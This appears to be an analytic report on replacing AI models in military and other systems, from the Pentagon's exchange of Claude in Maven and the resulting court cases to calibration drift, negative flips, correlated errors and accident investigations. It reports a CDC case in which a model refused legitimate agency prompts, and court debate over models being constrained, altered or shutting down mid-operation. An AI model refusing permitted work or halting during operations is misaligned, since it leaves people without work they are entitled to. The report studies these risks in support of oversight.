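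The phrase "Claude code" leaves some doubt about how much of this there was. It could refer to Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, although CSIS found no public confirmation that it was used on Maven. The distinction affects how much work a swap takes, because ordinary software keeps running without the tool that wrote it, but a prompt written for one model may not suit the next.

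Security added more delay. Michael said in 2026 that he could not just turn on other models because classified systems take so much integration work. Kahn told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

The department also had to find every place where Claude was in use, both in its own systems and among contractors, who had built Claude into products or used it to create them. Hegseth chose to exclude the company completely, and the appeals court accepted that an inquiry into every contractor's uses would have been slow, expensive and uncertain. This suggests that the department had no complete list of those uses. A prime contractor may know which models it has licensed but not which of its suppliers' tools call them.

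### How long it took and how the Pentagon judged the replacements

In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that about 90% of the work had moved and that the Maven part was finished "months ago". If he is right, replacing the model in Maven took at most about four or five months from Trump's order.

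The rest of the work ran past the 180-day deadline. On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools and had moved its intelligence analysis in Maven to other models (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, BBC News Mundo, 2026). A South Korean account of the same story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude. It gives the delay as about two months, but counting from the deadline gives about five weeks at most.

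Much less is public about how well the new models do the work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how the department used to check each new version of Claude. Cloud providers and the department tested its security, then gave it prompts that imitated real tasks and compared its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic answered questions but did not run or supervise the evaluation. The replacements may have gone through the same procedure, but the department does not appear to have published any results for Maven or anything else.

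It has instead offered Michael's account of what users think. He told reporters that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both". Users' opinions are useful, and different models may suit different missions, as Michael said. However, he had led the negotiations that ended in Anthropic's exclusion, and he was comparing new versions of ChatGPT with whichever versions of Claude the users remembered. Speed is also not a measure of accuracy. An intelligence officer would want to know how often each model misses an important report or makes a claim the sources don't support.

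The official who complained about GenAI.mil's missing programming interface also told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This complaint points in the other direction but is no better as evidence. GenAI.mil is a separate platform from Maven, and the official was comparing two working environments, so the models may account for little of the difference.

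Kahn, who studies the problem, had warned in March about the first weeks after the change. Users learn by trial and error which of a model's answers need a second look, so they would go on checking for Claude's mistakes while its successor made different ones. She expected a slightly higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, and thought the heaviest users had the most to relearn. To test her forecast, the department would have to compare the errors that Maven's users caught before and after the exchange, but no such study appears to be public.

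The one documented case of a mismatch comes from a civilian agency and involved two versions of the same vendor's product. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and the model interrupted legitimate work by refusing some of the agency's prompts. Refusals are easier to notice than worse summaries, so the users at least knew that something was wrong. Anthropic and its partners worked with the government to fix the problem.

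### What the courts decided

Anthropic challenged its exclusion in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On August 27, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the designation under the older law, section 3252 of Title 10, was illegal. That section covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had no sound basis for expecting sabotage. It also noted that on March 4, the day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here". The court said the department could choose another vendor but could not impose these penalties.

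The technical findings are useful beyond this case. In a four-page memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of an operation, and that the model could "drift" as the company introduced new data. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that an installed model is static and that the company cannot access it, change it or shut it down. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model and the customer has to install it in place of the old one. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" AI model.

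A month later the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the majority read as covering "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the majority wrote, as quoted by Bot Mutiny. Anthropic said it had no remote off switch, but the judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". They took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

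Judge Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should mean something deliberate and deceptive, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and that Anthropic had enforced its limits openly. She also pointed out that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts reached opposite results but disagreed less about the technology. Both accepted that a vendor can influence its model through new versions, but they differed on whether this danger justifies excluding the vendor. The California court observed that the department could test every version before using it, and that the government had not explained why such tests would miss drift or hidden bias. The appeals court's majority thought the risk was enough for a Secretary to act on. Its reasoning about new versions applies equally to OpenAI, Google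 and xAI, which also shape their models through training, so replacing Anthropic with them did not remove the risk. Anthropic differed from them in refusing a contract term, and the majority said the department had excluded it for that refusal.

In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing, and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for this forecast. Even if Anthropic wins, the department would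 still have to rebuild whatever it has since adapted to other models.

The government never broke with Anthropic completely. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model that the company was offering for defensive cybersecurity. The California court treated this as evidence against the claim that Anthropic was a saboteur.

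### Two vendors' software on two uncrewed jets

The Air Force planned for interchangeable software from the start in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics built one prototype, the YFQ-42A, which first flew in August 2025. Anduril built the other, the YFQ-44A, which first flew that October. The aircraft's flight software keeps it stable in the air, while separate mission-autonomy software determines how to carry out a task. The Air Force paired the YFQ-42A with mission software from Collins Aerospace, a division of RTX, and the YFQ-44A with Shield AI's Hivemind. In February 2026 it announced that it was integrating both software packages through the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, the template on the Navy's list of standards.

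Neither Collins nor Shield AI built the aircraft its software was to control. This is good evidence that a government template can separate the choice of software from the choice of airframe, which the Pentagon wants from modular design. It is weaker evidence about swaps, because each aircraft was assigned a different product. If one jet performs a task better, testers can't easily tell whether the software or the airframe is the reason. They would learn more by running both products on the same aircraft, with the same task and the same pilot giving orders. The pilot's role matters because two products can accept the same instruction to search an area but fly it quite differently, and the pilot has to predict where the uncrewed jet will be.

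### Rival planners in the DASH experiments

The Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments tested several vendors' software on one battle-management function alongside human crews. In DASH 2, the fastest tools produced about 300 options per problem. If 70% were valid, the rate for one algorithm before the adjustment mentioned earlier, about 90 would be invalid. At 90%, about 30 would be. No officer can read 300 options in a minute, so the result depends on which few the software ranks highest, and the overall validity rate doesn't show whether invalid options are among them.

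Officers in the experiments have raised the same doubt about the fuller plans that AI tools generate. The tools produce more courses of action than people do, and much faster, but not all of them are usable. A plan can satisfy every rule in the software and still fail for a reason an experienced planner would see, such as a sensor that can't work in that day's weather. People have to spend time rejecting such plans, which reduces the time the tools save.

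The DASH crews had not used any one tool for long, and no unit depended on the results. The experiment could help a buyer choose a module, but it could not show how hard it would be to replace that module later.

### How much work lay outside the module

In DASH, the work outside the software was mainly setting problems and judging answers. Judging was the hard part, because someone has to decide what makes a recommendation valid, and a buyer would need that standard again for every later version. For the uncrewed jets, most of the outside work came before the software arrived. The government wrote the template, and the aircraft makers and software companies built to it. That work should be useful again with each new supplier, if the template includes what the next product needs to send.

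Maven required the most work, about seven months in all. Installation took minutes by one account, but the department and its contractors also had to find where their systems used Claude, get security approval for other models, rewrite prompts, rebuild workflows and sign contracts on different terms. Users also had to learn which mistakes the new models made.

Some of that was due to the circumstances. The order came suddenly, in wartime, and the department had no second language model running on its classified networks. With several models now in place, the next exchange could be much quicker, because staff could run the old and new models side by side before switching. But they would have to keep the prompts and workflows working for each model and repeat the checks whenever any of them changed. Palantir had announced its partnership to bring Claude to classified networks only in November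 2024, so all the work that had to be redone had built up in about 15 months.

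## Why can a better module make the whole system worse?

Much of the work of replacing Claude in Maven involved the prompts and workflows around it. The same difficulty arises in any system where one learned model feeds another. A new module can be more accurate than the old one and send correctly formatted messages, yet still make the system's results worse.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, gives the best-known account of this problem. It calls the problem entanglement and sums it up as "changing anything changes everything". A model with many inputs learns how much weight to give each one, given all the others. If one input starts to behave differently, the old weights no longer fit, and retraining may shift all of them. Adding an input, removing one or changing a setting can have the same effect.

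Ordinary software largely avoids this problem because a developer can write down what a module must do, and others can rely on that description. But engineers turn to machine learning when nobody can write the desired behaviour as rules, so the replacement for a learned module has a format to match but no full specification of behaviour. Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and reported no experiments, but other researchers have since measured several of the effects they described.

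### A shared format without a shared meaning

Two systems have syntactic interoperability if each can read the other's messages, and semantic interoperability if they also attach the same meaning to them. Guertin, a former head of Navy acquisition and of the Pentagon's operational testing office, and two specialists in open architecture stress this difference in *Sustained Innovation Through Composable Systems* (2025). They use a published scale on which systems become composable only at the fifth level, where engineers have modelled both the meaning and the use of the data. The usual tools for automatically building and deploying software cover only the first two levels, technical connection and syntax.

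Suppose the old classifier's vendor used the label "launcher" only for vehicles that can fire missiles. The new vendor trained its classifier on images in which lorries carrying spare missiles were also labelled "launcher". Both classifiers send "launcher", which is on the approved list, so the new one passes the interface test. The prioritiser then ranks supply lorries as if they could fire. Each module works as its maker intended, and a written definition of "launcher" would have exposed the mismatch before installation.

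A confidence score is harder to define. One standard for reporting targets detected in video includes a field called "Target Confidence Level", according to *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags*, a list of the standard's fields from the software company ImpleoTV. A receiving program can therefore find the number, but the field's name doesn't show how far to trust it. Sculley and colleagues warned against passing such values around without information about which model produced them or how to use them. A precise definition, such as "the probability that the label is correct", would help, but the number would still be the model's own estimate, and one model can overestimate that probability while another underestimates it.

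### What happens to a threshold of 0.9

Calibration is how well a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. If a classifier gives 100 tracks a score of about 0.9 and 90 of the labels are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. A model can be good at ranking tracks from most to least suspicious and still be badly calibrated.

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier processes 1,000 tracks in an eight-hour shift, of which 50 are hostile. It sends an officer every track it scores above a threshold. The new model ranks tracks better than the old one but gives higher scores overall.

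| | Old model, threshold 0.9 | New model, threshold 0.9 | New model, threshold 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks sent on | 40 | 48 | 45 |
| Hostile tracks missed | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Other tracks sent on | 10 | 57 | 5 |
| Share of sent tracks that are hostile | 80% | 46% | 90% |
| Officer's time for each track | 9.6 minutes | 4.6 minutes | 9.6 minutes |

With the threshold left at 0.9, more than half of the tracks that reach the officer are false alarms, and the officer has less than half as long to check each one. Harmless tracks outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1, so letting through 6% of the harmless tracks instead of 1% is enough to overload the officer. At 0.97, the new model produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than the old one, for the same workload. The swap therefore improves the system, but only after somebody raises the threshold, which is set outside the module.

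The right threshold may not be 0.97, either. At 0.9 the new model misses only two hostile tracks, and a commander expecting a missile attack might accept 57 false alarms to get that. Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing which mistakes to risk. The classifier's vendor doesn't know how many officers are on shift or how much harm a miss would cause. The officer sees only the tracks that passed the threshold, so they can't count the misses.

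That leaves the integrator as the natural choice to set the threshold. It can run both models on the same tracks, for which the correct answers are known, and measure the misses and false alarms at each setting. The commander should approve the balance between the two, and the integrator should set the threshold for each new model to match. Sculley and colleagues warned that an update can invalidate a threshold set by hand, and that resetting many of them by hand is slow and error-prone. They suggested learning thresholds from examples held back from training.

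Language models that grade documents are a real case to compare, because they also turn a judgement into a number that someone checks against a cut-off. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score 348 research proposals under the same instructions. Changing the version replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Qwen became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, while Gemma seemed stricter on specially constructed proposals but not clearly so on ordinary ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each.

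*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that all five version changes it covered shifted severity, but not in a consistent direction. An integrator therefore can't apply a standard correction to every new release.

Zhang and Yang separate three kinds of change. If only the scale of the scores has shifted, recalibration is enough. If the order of the items has changed, recalibration can't restore it, so someone has to score the items again. If the scores have bunched together, as Mistral's did, the new model should not be used for that task. Zhang and Yang fitted a single correction curve to the scores, which corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals had shifted. Moving the threshold works in the invented example because the new classifier ranks items better than the old one did.

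### Fewer errors, but different ones

A new model can also fail on cases that the old one got right. Researchers call these negative flips. The negative flip rate is the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong.

*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) measured how often updates of small open-weight models led to wrong answers on questions the old model had answered correctly. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on 3,000 multiple-choice questions rose by 2.1 percentage points. Yet the new model got 365 of the old model's 1,245 correct answers wrong, a rate of 29.3%, while correctly answering about 430 questions that the old model had failed. On school-level arithmetic problems, the rate for the same update was only 2.6%, so the danger depends heavily on the task.

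Some of those 365 flips may be luck. Sheng and Lu took one answer per question from each model, and on the multiple-choice test the models had to answer without reasoning first, so a near-guess could easily change if the question were asked again. To account for chance, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, asked each of three OpenAI models 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and the fall passed a statistical test. When they shuffled the version labels 1,000 times to see what chance alone would produce, they found almost no false positives.

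From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average scores rose on all three of their benchmarks, but some questions still became reliably worse:

- On advanced knowledge questions, the average rose by 2.3 points while 5.0% of questions got worse.
- On olympiad mathematics, the average rose by 7.3 points while 6.0% got worse.
- On instruction following, the average rose by 1.9 points while 8.3% got worse.

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models still had room to improve or decline, so the shares would probably be smaller for tasks that are easy for every version. Identifying a vehicle through smoke or under a camouflage net is unlikely to be that easy.

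An average also counts every mistake equally. If a new classifier gets better at recognizing tanks and worse at recognizing ambulances, its overall score may rise because the test set contains more tanks. A buyer who sees only the overall scores would choose the new classifier.

Engineers can try to guess which answers have flipped and send those cases back to the old model. Sheng and Lu found no single warning sign that worked across tasks and updates. In three trials, they used signals that compare the two versions to send the riskiest 10% of cases to the old model. Only one trial showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points. Developers can also try to prevent flips during training. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a method for image classifiers that reduces flips on familiar classes but may leave the model weaker on new ones. That is a poor trade-off if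 the military bought the new classifier to recognise a new type of drone.

### Prompts and modules fitted to the old model

Later modules adapt to an earlier module's faults. Suppose the old classifier always scored lorries too high, and the prioritiser learned from past data to discount them. If a new classifier scores lorries correctly, the prioritiser will still discount them, and real threats will drop down the list. Sculley and colleagues described how silently correcting a badly calibrated input can harm a model that has learned to compensate for the error. If engineers stack several models that each correct for the one before, improving any single part can make the whole system worse.

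The integrator may not know which modules have adapted, because other teams may be reading the classifier's output from a log or a shared database without having told anyone. Sculley and colleagues called these undeclared consumers. One example would be a logistics tool that estimates enemy fuel needs from the classifier's labels. Its forecasts would change after the swap, and its users couldn't see why.

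Retraining the later modules seems the natural remedy. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, showed that it doesn't always work. They defined a self-defeating improvement as a case where a better upstream model makes a downstream model worse even after the downstream model has been retrained on the new inputs. They split the downstream model's excess error, compared with the best possible model, into three parts:

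excess error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error comes from the first model's output. An image model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may do so by treating all dogs alike, so a second model can no longer use its output to identify breeds. Approximation error grows if the second model is too simple to use the better input, and estimation error grows if the second model would need more training examples than it has. Improving the first model's accuracy can raise any of these three errors. Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating improvements in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians in stereo images.

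Prompts can fit a model just as closely. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes a change of models at Tursio, whose software turns business questions into database searches. Tursio's prompts passed every test with GPT-4-32k, but only 98% with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. The newer models sometimes invented column names or failed to sort results when a question mentioned "the last three months". GPT-4.5-preview also added messages that the next program couldn't read. The comparison favours the old model because Tursio had refined the prompts until they worked with it, but any command system that has used one model for a year will also have prompts fitted to that model. With rewritten prompts, GPT-4.1 passed every test.

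Xu and Wu found that such a decline can come almost entirely from formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under looser marking, which forgives small differences in layout. A program that expects an exact layout would have failed more often, though a person reading the answers would hardly have noticed.

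The most dangerous failures produce a well-formed answer. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to open-source software after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew models. Two people checked 180 of these migrations by hand and found that the application had failed silently in 14. One program that identified dog breeds had begun to answer "Golden Retriever" every time, because its error-handling code returned an answer in the right format when the model was missing. Similarly, if a prioritiser received "lorry, 0.95" for every track, the format would give it no grounds to reject the answer.

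Swaps made at the same time can interact. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) describes a system for detecting fake medical images that accepted seven changes in one batch, each safe individually. Together they reversed the balance of its errors, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes, and ten further rounds of changes did not restore the earlier balance. A command system that takes new models from four vendors within a month of release could easily face several changes in the same week.

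### Modules that fail together

Designers often use one module to check another, which works best if the two make different mistakes. Sculley and colleagues pointed out that improving one module in a group can make the group less accurate if that module's remaining errors now resemble those of the others.

Suppose a classifier misses 10% of hostile tracks. An older checking program, built on hand-written rules, misses 15%, and its errors are independent of the classifier's. Out of 1,000 hostile tracks, both will miss about 15. The military then replaces the checker with an AI model that misses only 10% but comes from the same base model as the classifier. If the correlation between their errors is 0.68, both will miss about 71. The pair now misses nearly five times as many hostile tracks, even though the new checker misses fewer on its own.

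The miss rates are invented, but the correlation comes from *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents answered yes-or-no forecasting questions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. N forecasters with an average error correlation of ρ are equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. Ten copies of one model were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten forecasters with the correlation found between different models would be equivalent to about 2.2.

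Models from different vendors can still make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini across 568 questions. Overlapping training data is one likely reason. The two experiments measured error differently, so their figures aren't directly comparable. In the second, some models may have seen the answers to a few questions during training.

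Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one includes. Many models fail on the same hard questions, which raises the correlation between their errors even if the models have nothing in common. The cause of shared errors matters less to an officer who relies on a second opinion, because a track that both modules misread is dangerous either way. It matters a great deal to a buyer, because choosing a different vendor helps only if the errors come from shared models or data.

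A military buyer may find it hard to tell whether two modules share a base model. Two companies can adapt the same model and sell the results under different names, and a modular contract that covers only the interface might not require them to disclose this.

### How much can better interfaces contain?

Guertin would object that many of these failures come from poor interfaces, not from modularity. In his view, engineers too often define only the format of a message and leave integrators to work out its meaning by hand. He and his co-authors want machine-readable contracts that define what each data item means, how to interpret it and how the module behaves. The Universal Data Description Language, for example, lets engineers record the context and intended use of data as well as its structure. With such contracts, a change inside one module should not spread through the system.

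Experience with language models partly supports this. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts et al., 2026) describes how a team replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The team rejected two of the eleven candidate models early because they couldn't reliably produce the required XML format. A third had the same fault until the team added examples to its prompt. The old prompt otherwise carried over "surprisingly well", and several candidates answered more questions correctly than Claude had. The strict format helped by exposing unsuitable models immediately. The task was also forgiving, because the model answered from supplied documents and could say it didn't know.

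Recalibration can also take little effort. Zhang and Yang propose running about 200 scoring calls on a fixed set of examples before a new model goes into use, to show whether it needs recalibration, rescoring or rejection. They chose the cut-offs after seeing some of their results, but the check then gave the matching diagnosis for two further pairs of models. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old module's output until engineers have vetted the new one, and restricting access so that nobody can use a module's output without declaring it.

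An integrator could write calibration into the contract, for example by requiring that about 90% of the tracks a classifier scores near 0.9 have the right label on a test set held by the government. Scores from different vendors would then mean roughly the same thing, at least for tracks like those in the test. It is uncertain how well the calibration would hold for other tracks, and a classifier calibrated on desert roads may need recalibrating for a port. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of AI reviewers, the gap between two versions of Claude Opus also varied by sample. It was 68 points on the main sample of papers but only 14 on a small set of 21.

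In Kim's study, a common connection layer, which lets software call different models in the same way, made it easier to change the model but gave nobody a reason to check the new one. Applications with such a layer needed fairly small fixes when a model disappeared, but 70% of the fixes still came after the shutdown date, compared with 72% for applications without one. Only 4.5% of the code changes mentioned a test suite in their descriptions.

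Negative flips and shared errors are harder to contain because they arise inside the modules. However "launcher" is defined, a new classifier can still miss one that its predecessor recognised. A contract could at least require each vendor to name its base model, so that the integrator can avoid using one version of a model to check another. Guertin and his co-authors don't claim that interfaces are enough for AI. They call for procedures for updating and recalibrating an AI-enabled system, monitoring its behaviour for drift and deciding when to reassess it.

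## What do past failures of joined-up systems show?

Most of the evidence on how one module can disrupt another comes from benchmarks and office software, where a wrong answer rarely hurts anyone. Accident investigators have found similar mismatches in a rocket, an air-defence battery and a warship. The rocket's engineers reused a component from an older rocket. The battery and the warship fired on their own side's aircraft after identification signals failed. None of these systems contained a learned AI model, so the accidents are limited evidence about swapping AI modules. But the investigators' accounts are far more detailed than anything published about the exchange of models in Maven.

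### Ariane 5: a proven part on a faster rocket

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course during its first flight, broke up and exploded near the launch site. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996), a report by nine independent experts, traces the loss to a navigation component almost the same as one used on Ariane 4.

This component, the inertial reference system, senses the rocket's motion and calculates its speed and the direction in which it points. It sends the results to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried two of these units with identical hardware and software, one active and one on standby. Before launch, a program in each unit works out which way is level and which way is north. This alignment program assumes that the rocket is standing still, but on Ariane 5 it kept running for about 40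 seconds after lift-off. The failure then took less than three seconds:

1. The program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value rose much higher than it ever had before.
2. The software tried to convert the value into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
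3. The standby unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. About a twentieth of a second later, the active unit did the same.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles hard over to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore its boosters away, and this set off the self-destruct system.

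The alignment program was still running because of an Ariane 4 requirement. If controllers halted an Ariane 4 countdown in its last seconds, keeping the program running let them resume without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but its developers kept it so the two rockets would share software. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change something that worked.

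Engineers had looked for this type of error and identified seven variables that might exceed their limits. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below a target of 80%, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was correct on Ariane 4 for the variable that later failed. But the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against trajectory data.

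The specification left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so the tests did too. Engineers tested the unit in environmental conditions harsher than Ariane 5 would meet, but nobody fed it data from a simulated Ariane 5 flight. When they simulated the whole flight, they replaced both units with software that imitated them. Other tests connected a real unit to the main computer, but only checked the electrical connection and the exchange of messages. The US law on modular systems requires a test of compliance with interface standards, which probably would not have caught the fault either.

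The engineers had planned to include the real units in the full simulations but dropped them in 1992, arguing that the units had already qualified individually and that the test signals could not match their precision. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought they missed the purpose of a system test, which is to check both the interfaces and the whole system in its particular use. After the accident, engineers ran the software with data from the flight and reproduced the failure.

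Nearly every part had done what its specification required. The shutdown made sense for a random hardware fault, because a healthy spare could take over, but a design error affects both copies of the same software. The fault arose at the boundary between the partners who knew how the rocket would fly and those who specified and built the unit. Nobody could have intervened during the flight. Reviewers could have found the assumption earlier, but the volume of documents had hidden it from outsiders.

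The board recommended switching off the alignment program at lift-off, putting trajectory data into specifications and tests, and running complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible before every mission. It also wanted suppliers to state all restrictions on the use of their equipment. It argued that software should be assumed faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

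### Patriot in 2003: when no reply meant a threat

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot missile system had the job of shooting down ballistic missiles. It had no general air-defence role, but its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On March 22 a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The display at a nearby Patriot battery marked it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The battery's equipment sent the aircraft an electronic challenge and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

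The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, lists a series of contributing factors, beginning with how Patriot classified targets. Its software recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification challenge. The criteria were very broad because they covered many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

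The challenge came from the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's IFF answers automatically. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted mode, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The ground crew had found Mode 4 working before the flight, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any challenge after that. The battery also had no Mode 1 codes loaded. The inquiry thought this made the accident more likely, although without power the Tornado's IFF might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

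The battery was poorly connected to other units because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Its crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through another battery. Inquiry members thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

As far as the crew could tell, the system was working. It had classified the target according to its criteria, and they had followed the rules of engagement. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and had included little on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The airmen couldn't see the problem either. They had a procedure for flying with a failed IFF, but could use it only if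 they knew about the failure.

In April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* names as Lieutenant Nathan White. Less is public about this case. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, published only a summary of its Patriot review and classified the rest. According to the summary, Patriot mistook one of the two aircraft for an anti-radiation missile and the other for a ballistic missile. Since the Tornado was mistaken for an anti-radiation missile, the F/A-18 must have been mistaken for a ballistic missile. In a third incident, a US pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

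The board noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Patriot destroyed two friendly aircraft, which was about one for every 20,000 flights but two for only nine missiles engaged. Its designers had made it largely automatic because a heavy missile attack would leave people too little time to respond, but in Iraq it faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

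The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will and money to fix it. The board also found that people tended to assume that systems such as Patriot and the Navy's Aegis routinely shared and matched their data, but the links and the overall information architecture did not yet exist. It still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, with eight of the nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful too.

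Both reviews called for changes to equipment and working practices. The British commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The Ministry of Defence reported that work on the recommendations was under way. The American board wanted a repair for Mode 4, safe corridors for returning aircraft, and new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

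### USS Gettysburg: faults in the log but not on the watch

By 2024 the US Navy had a newer form of IFF, Mode 5, and many more data links than the battery in Kuwait. Yet shortly before midnight GMT on December 21, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet from its own strike group over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. Both crews survived. A year later the Navy released a redacted investigation, which TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes at length.

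Gettysburg directed air and missile defence for the group around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. To track and identify what was in the air, it depended on its own radar and three other systems: Link 16, a radio network that ships and aircraft use to exchange positions and orders; the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC), which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft; and Mode 5, which identifies friendly aircraft. All three had known faults when the ship deployed, according to *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026) by Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer who worked from the Navy's report.

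According to TWZ's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*, the ship was the first of its class to go through a deep modernisation, with significant upgrades to its air defences. There is no public evidence that the modernisation caused the faults.

Sailors described several intermittent IFF problems. The display could show old data, leave out Mode 5 replies or fail to match them with the tracks from CEC. In the week before the accident, the watch officer's log recorded an average of eleven Mode 5 failures a day. The last five hours brought five more failures and resets, which nobody reported up the chain of command. The people on watch when the ship fired did not know that IFF wasn't working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes investigators describing an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly.

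Shukla and Air Force Times give the sequence of events that evening:

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | Gettysburg reports the loss of Link 16, which stays down until just after 21:00. |
| 20:03 | Jets that have attacked Houthi forces in Yemen start back. A radar plane tracks eight more incoming threats. |
| 21:51 | The last of the strike aircraft is back on the carrier. Some patrol jets and tankers are still flying. |
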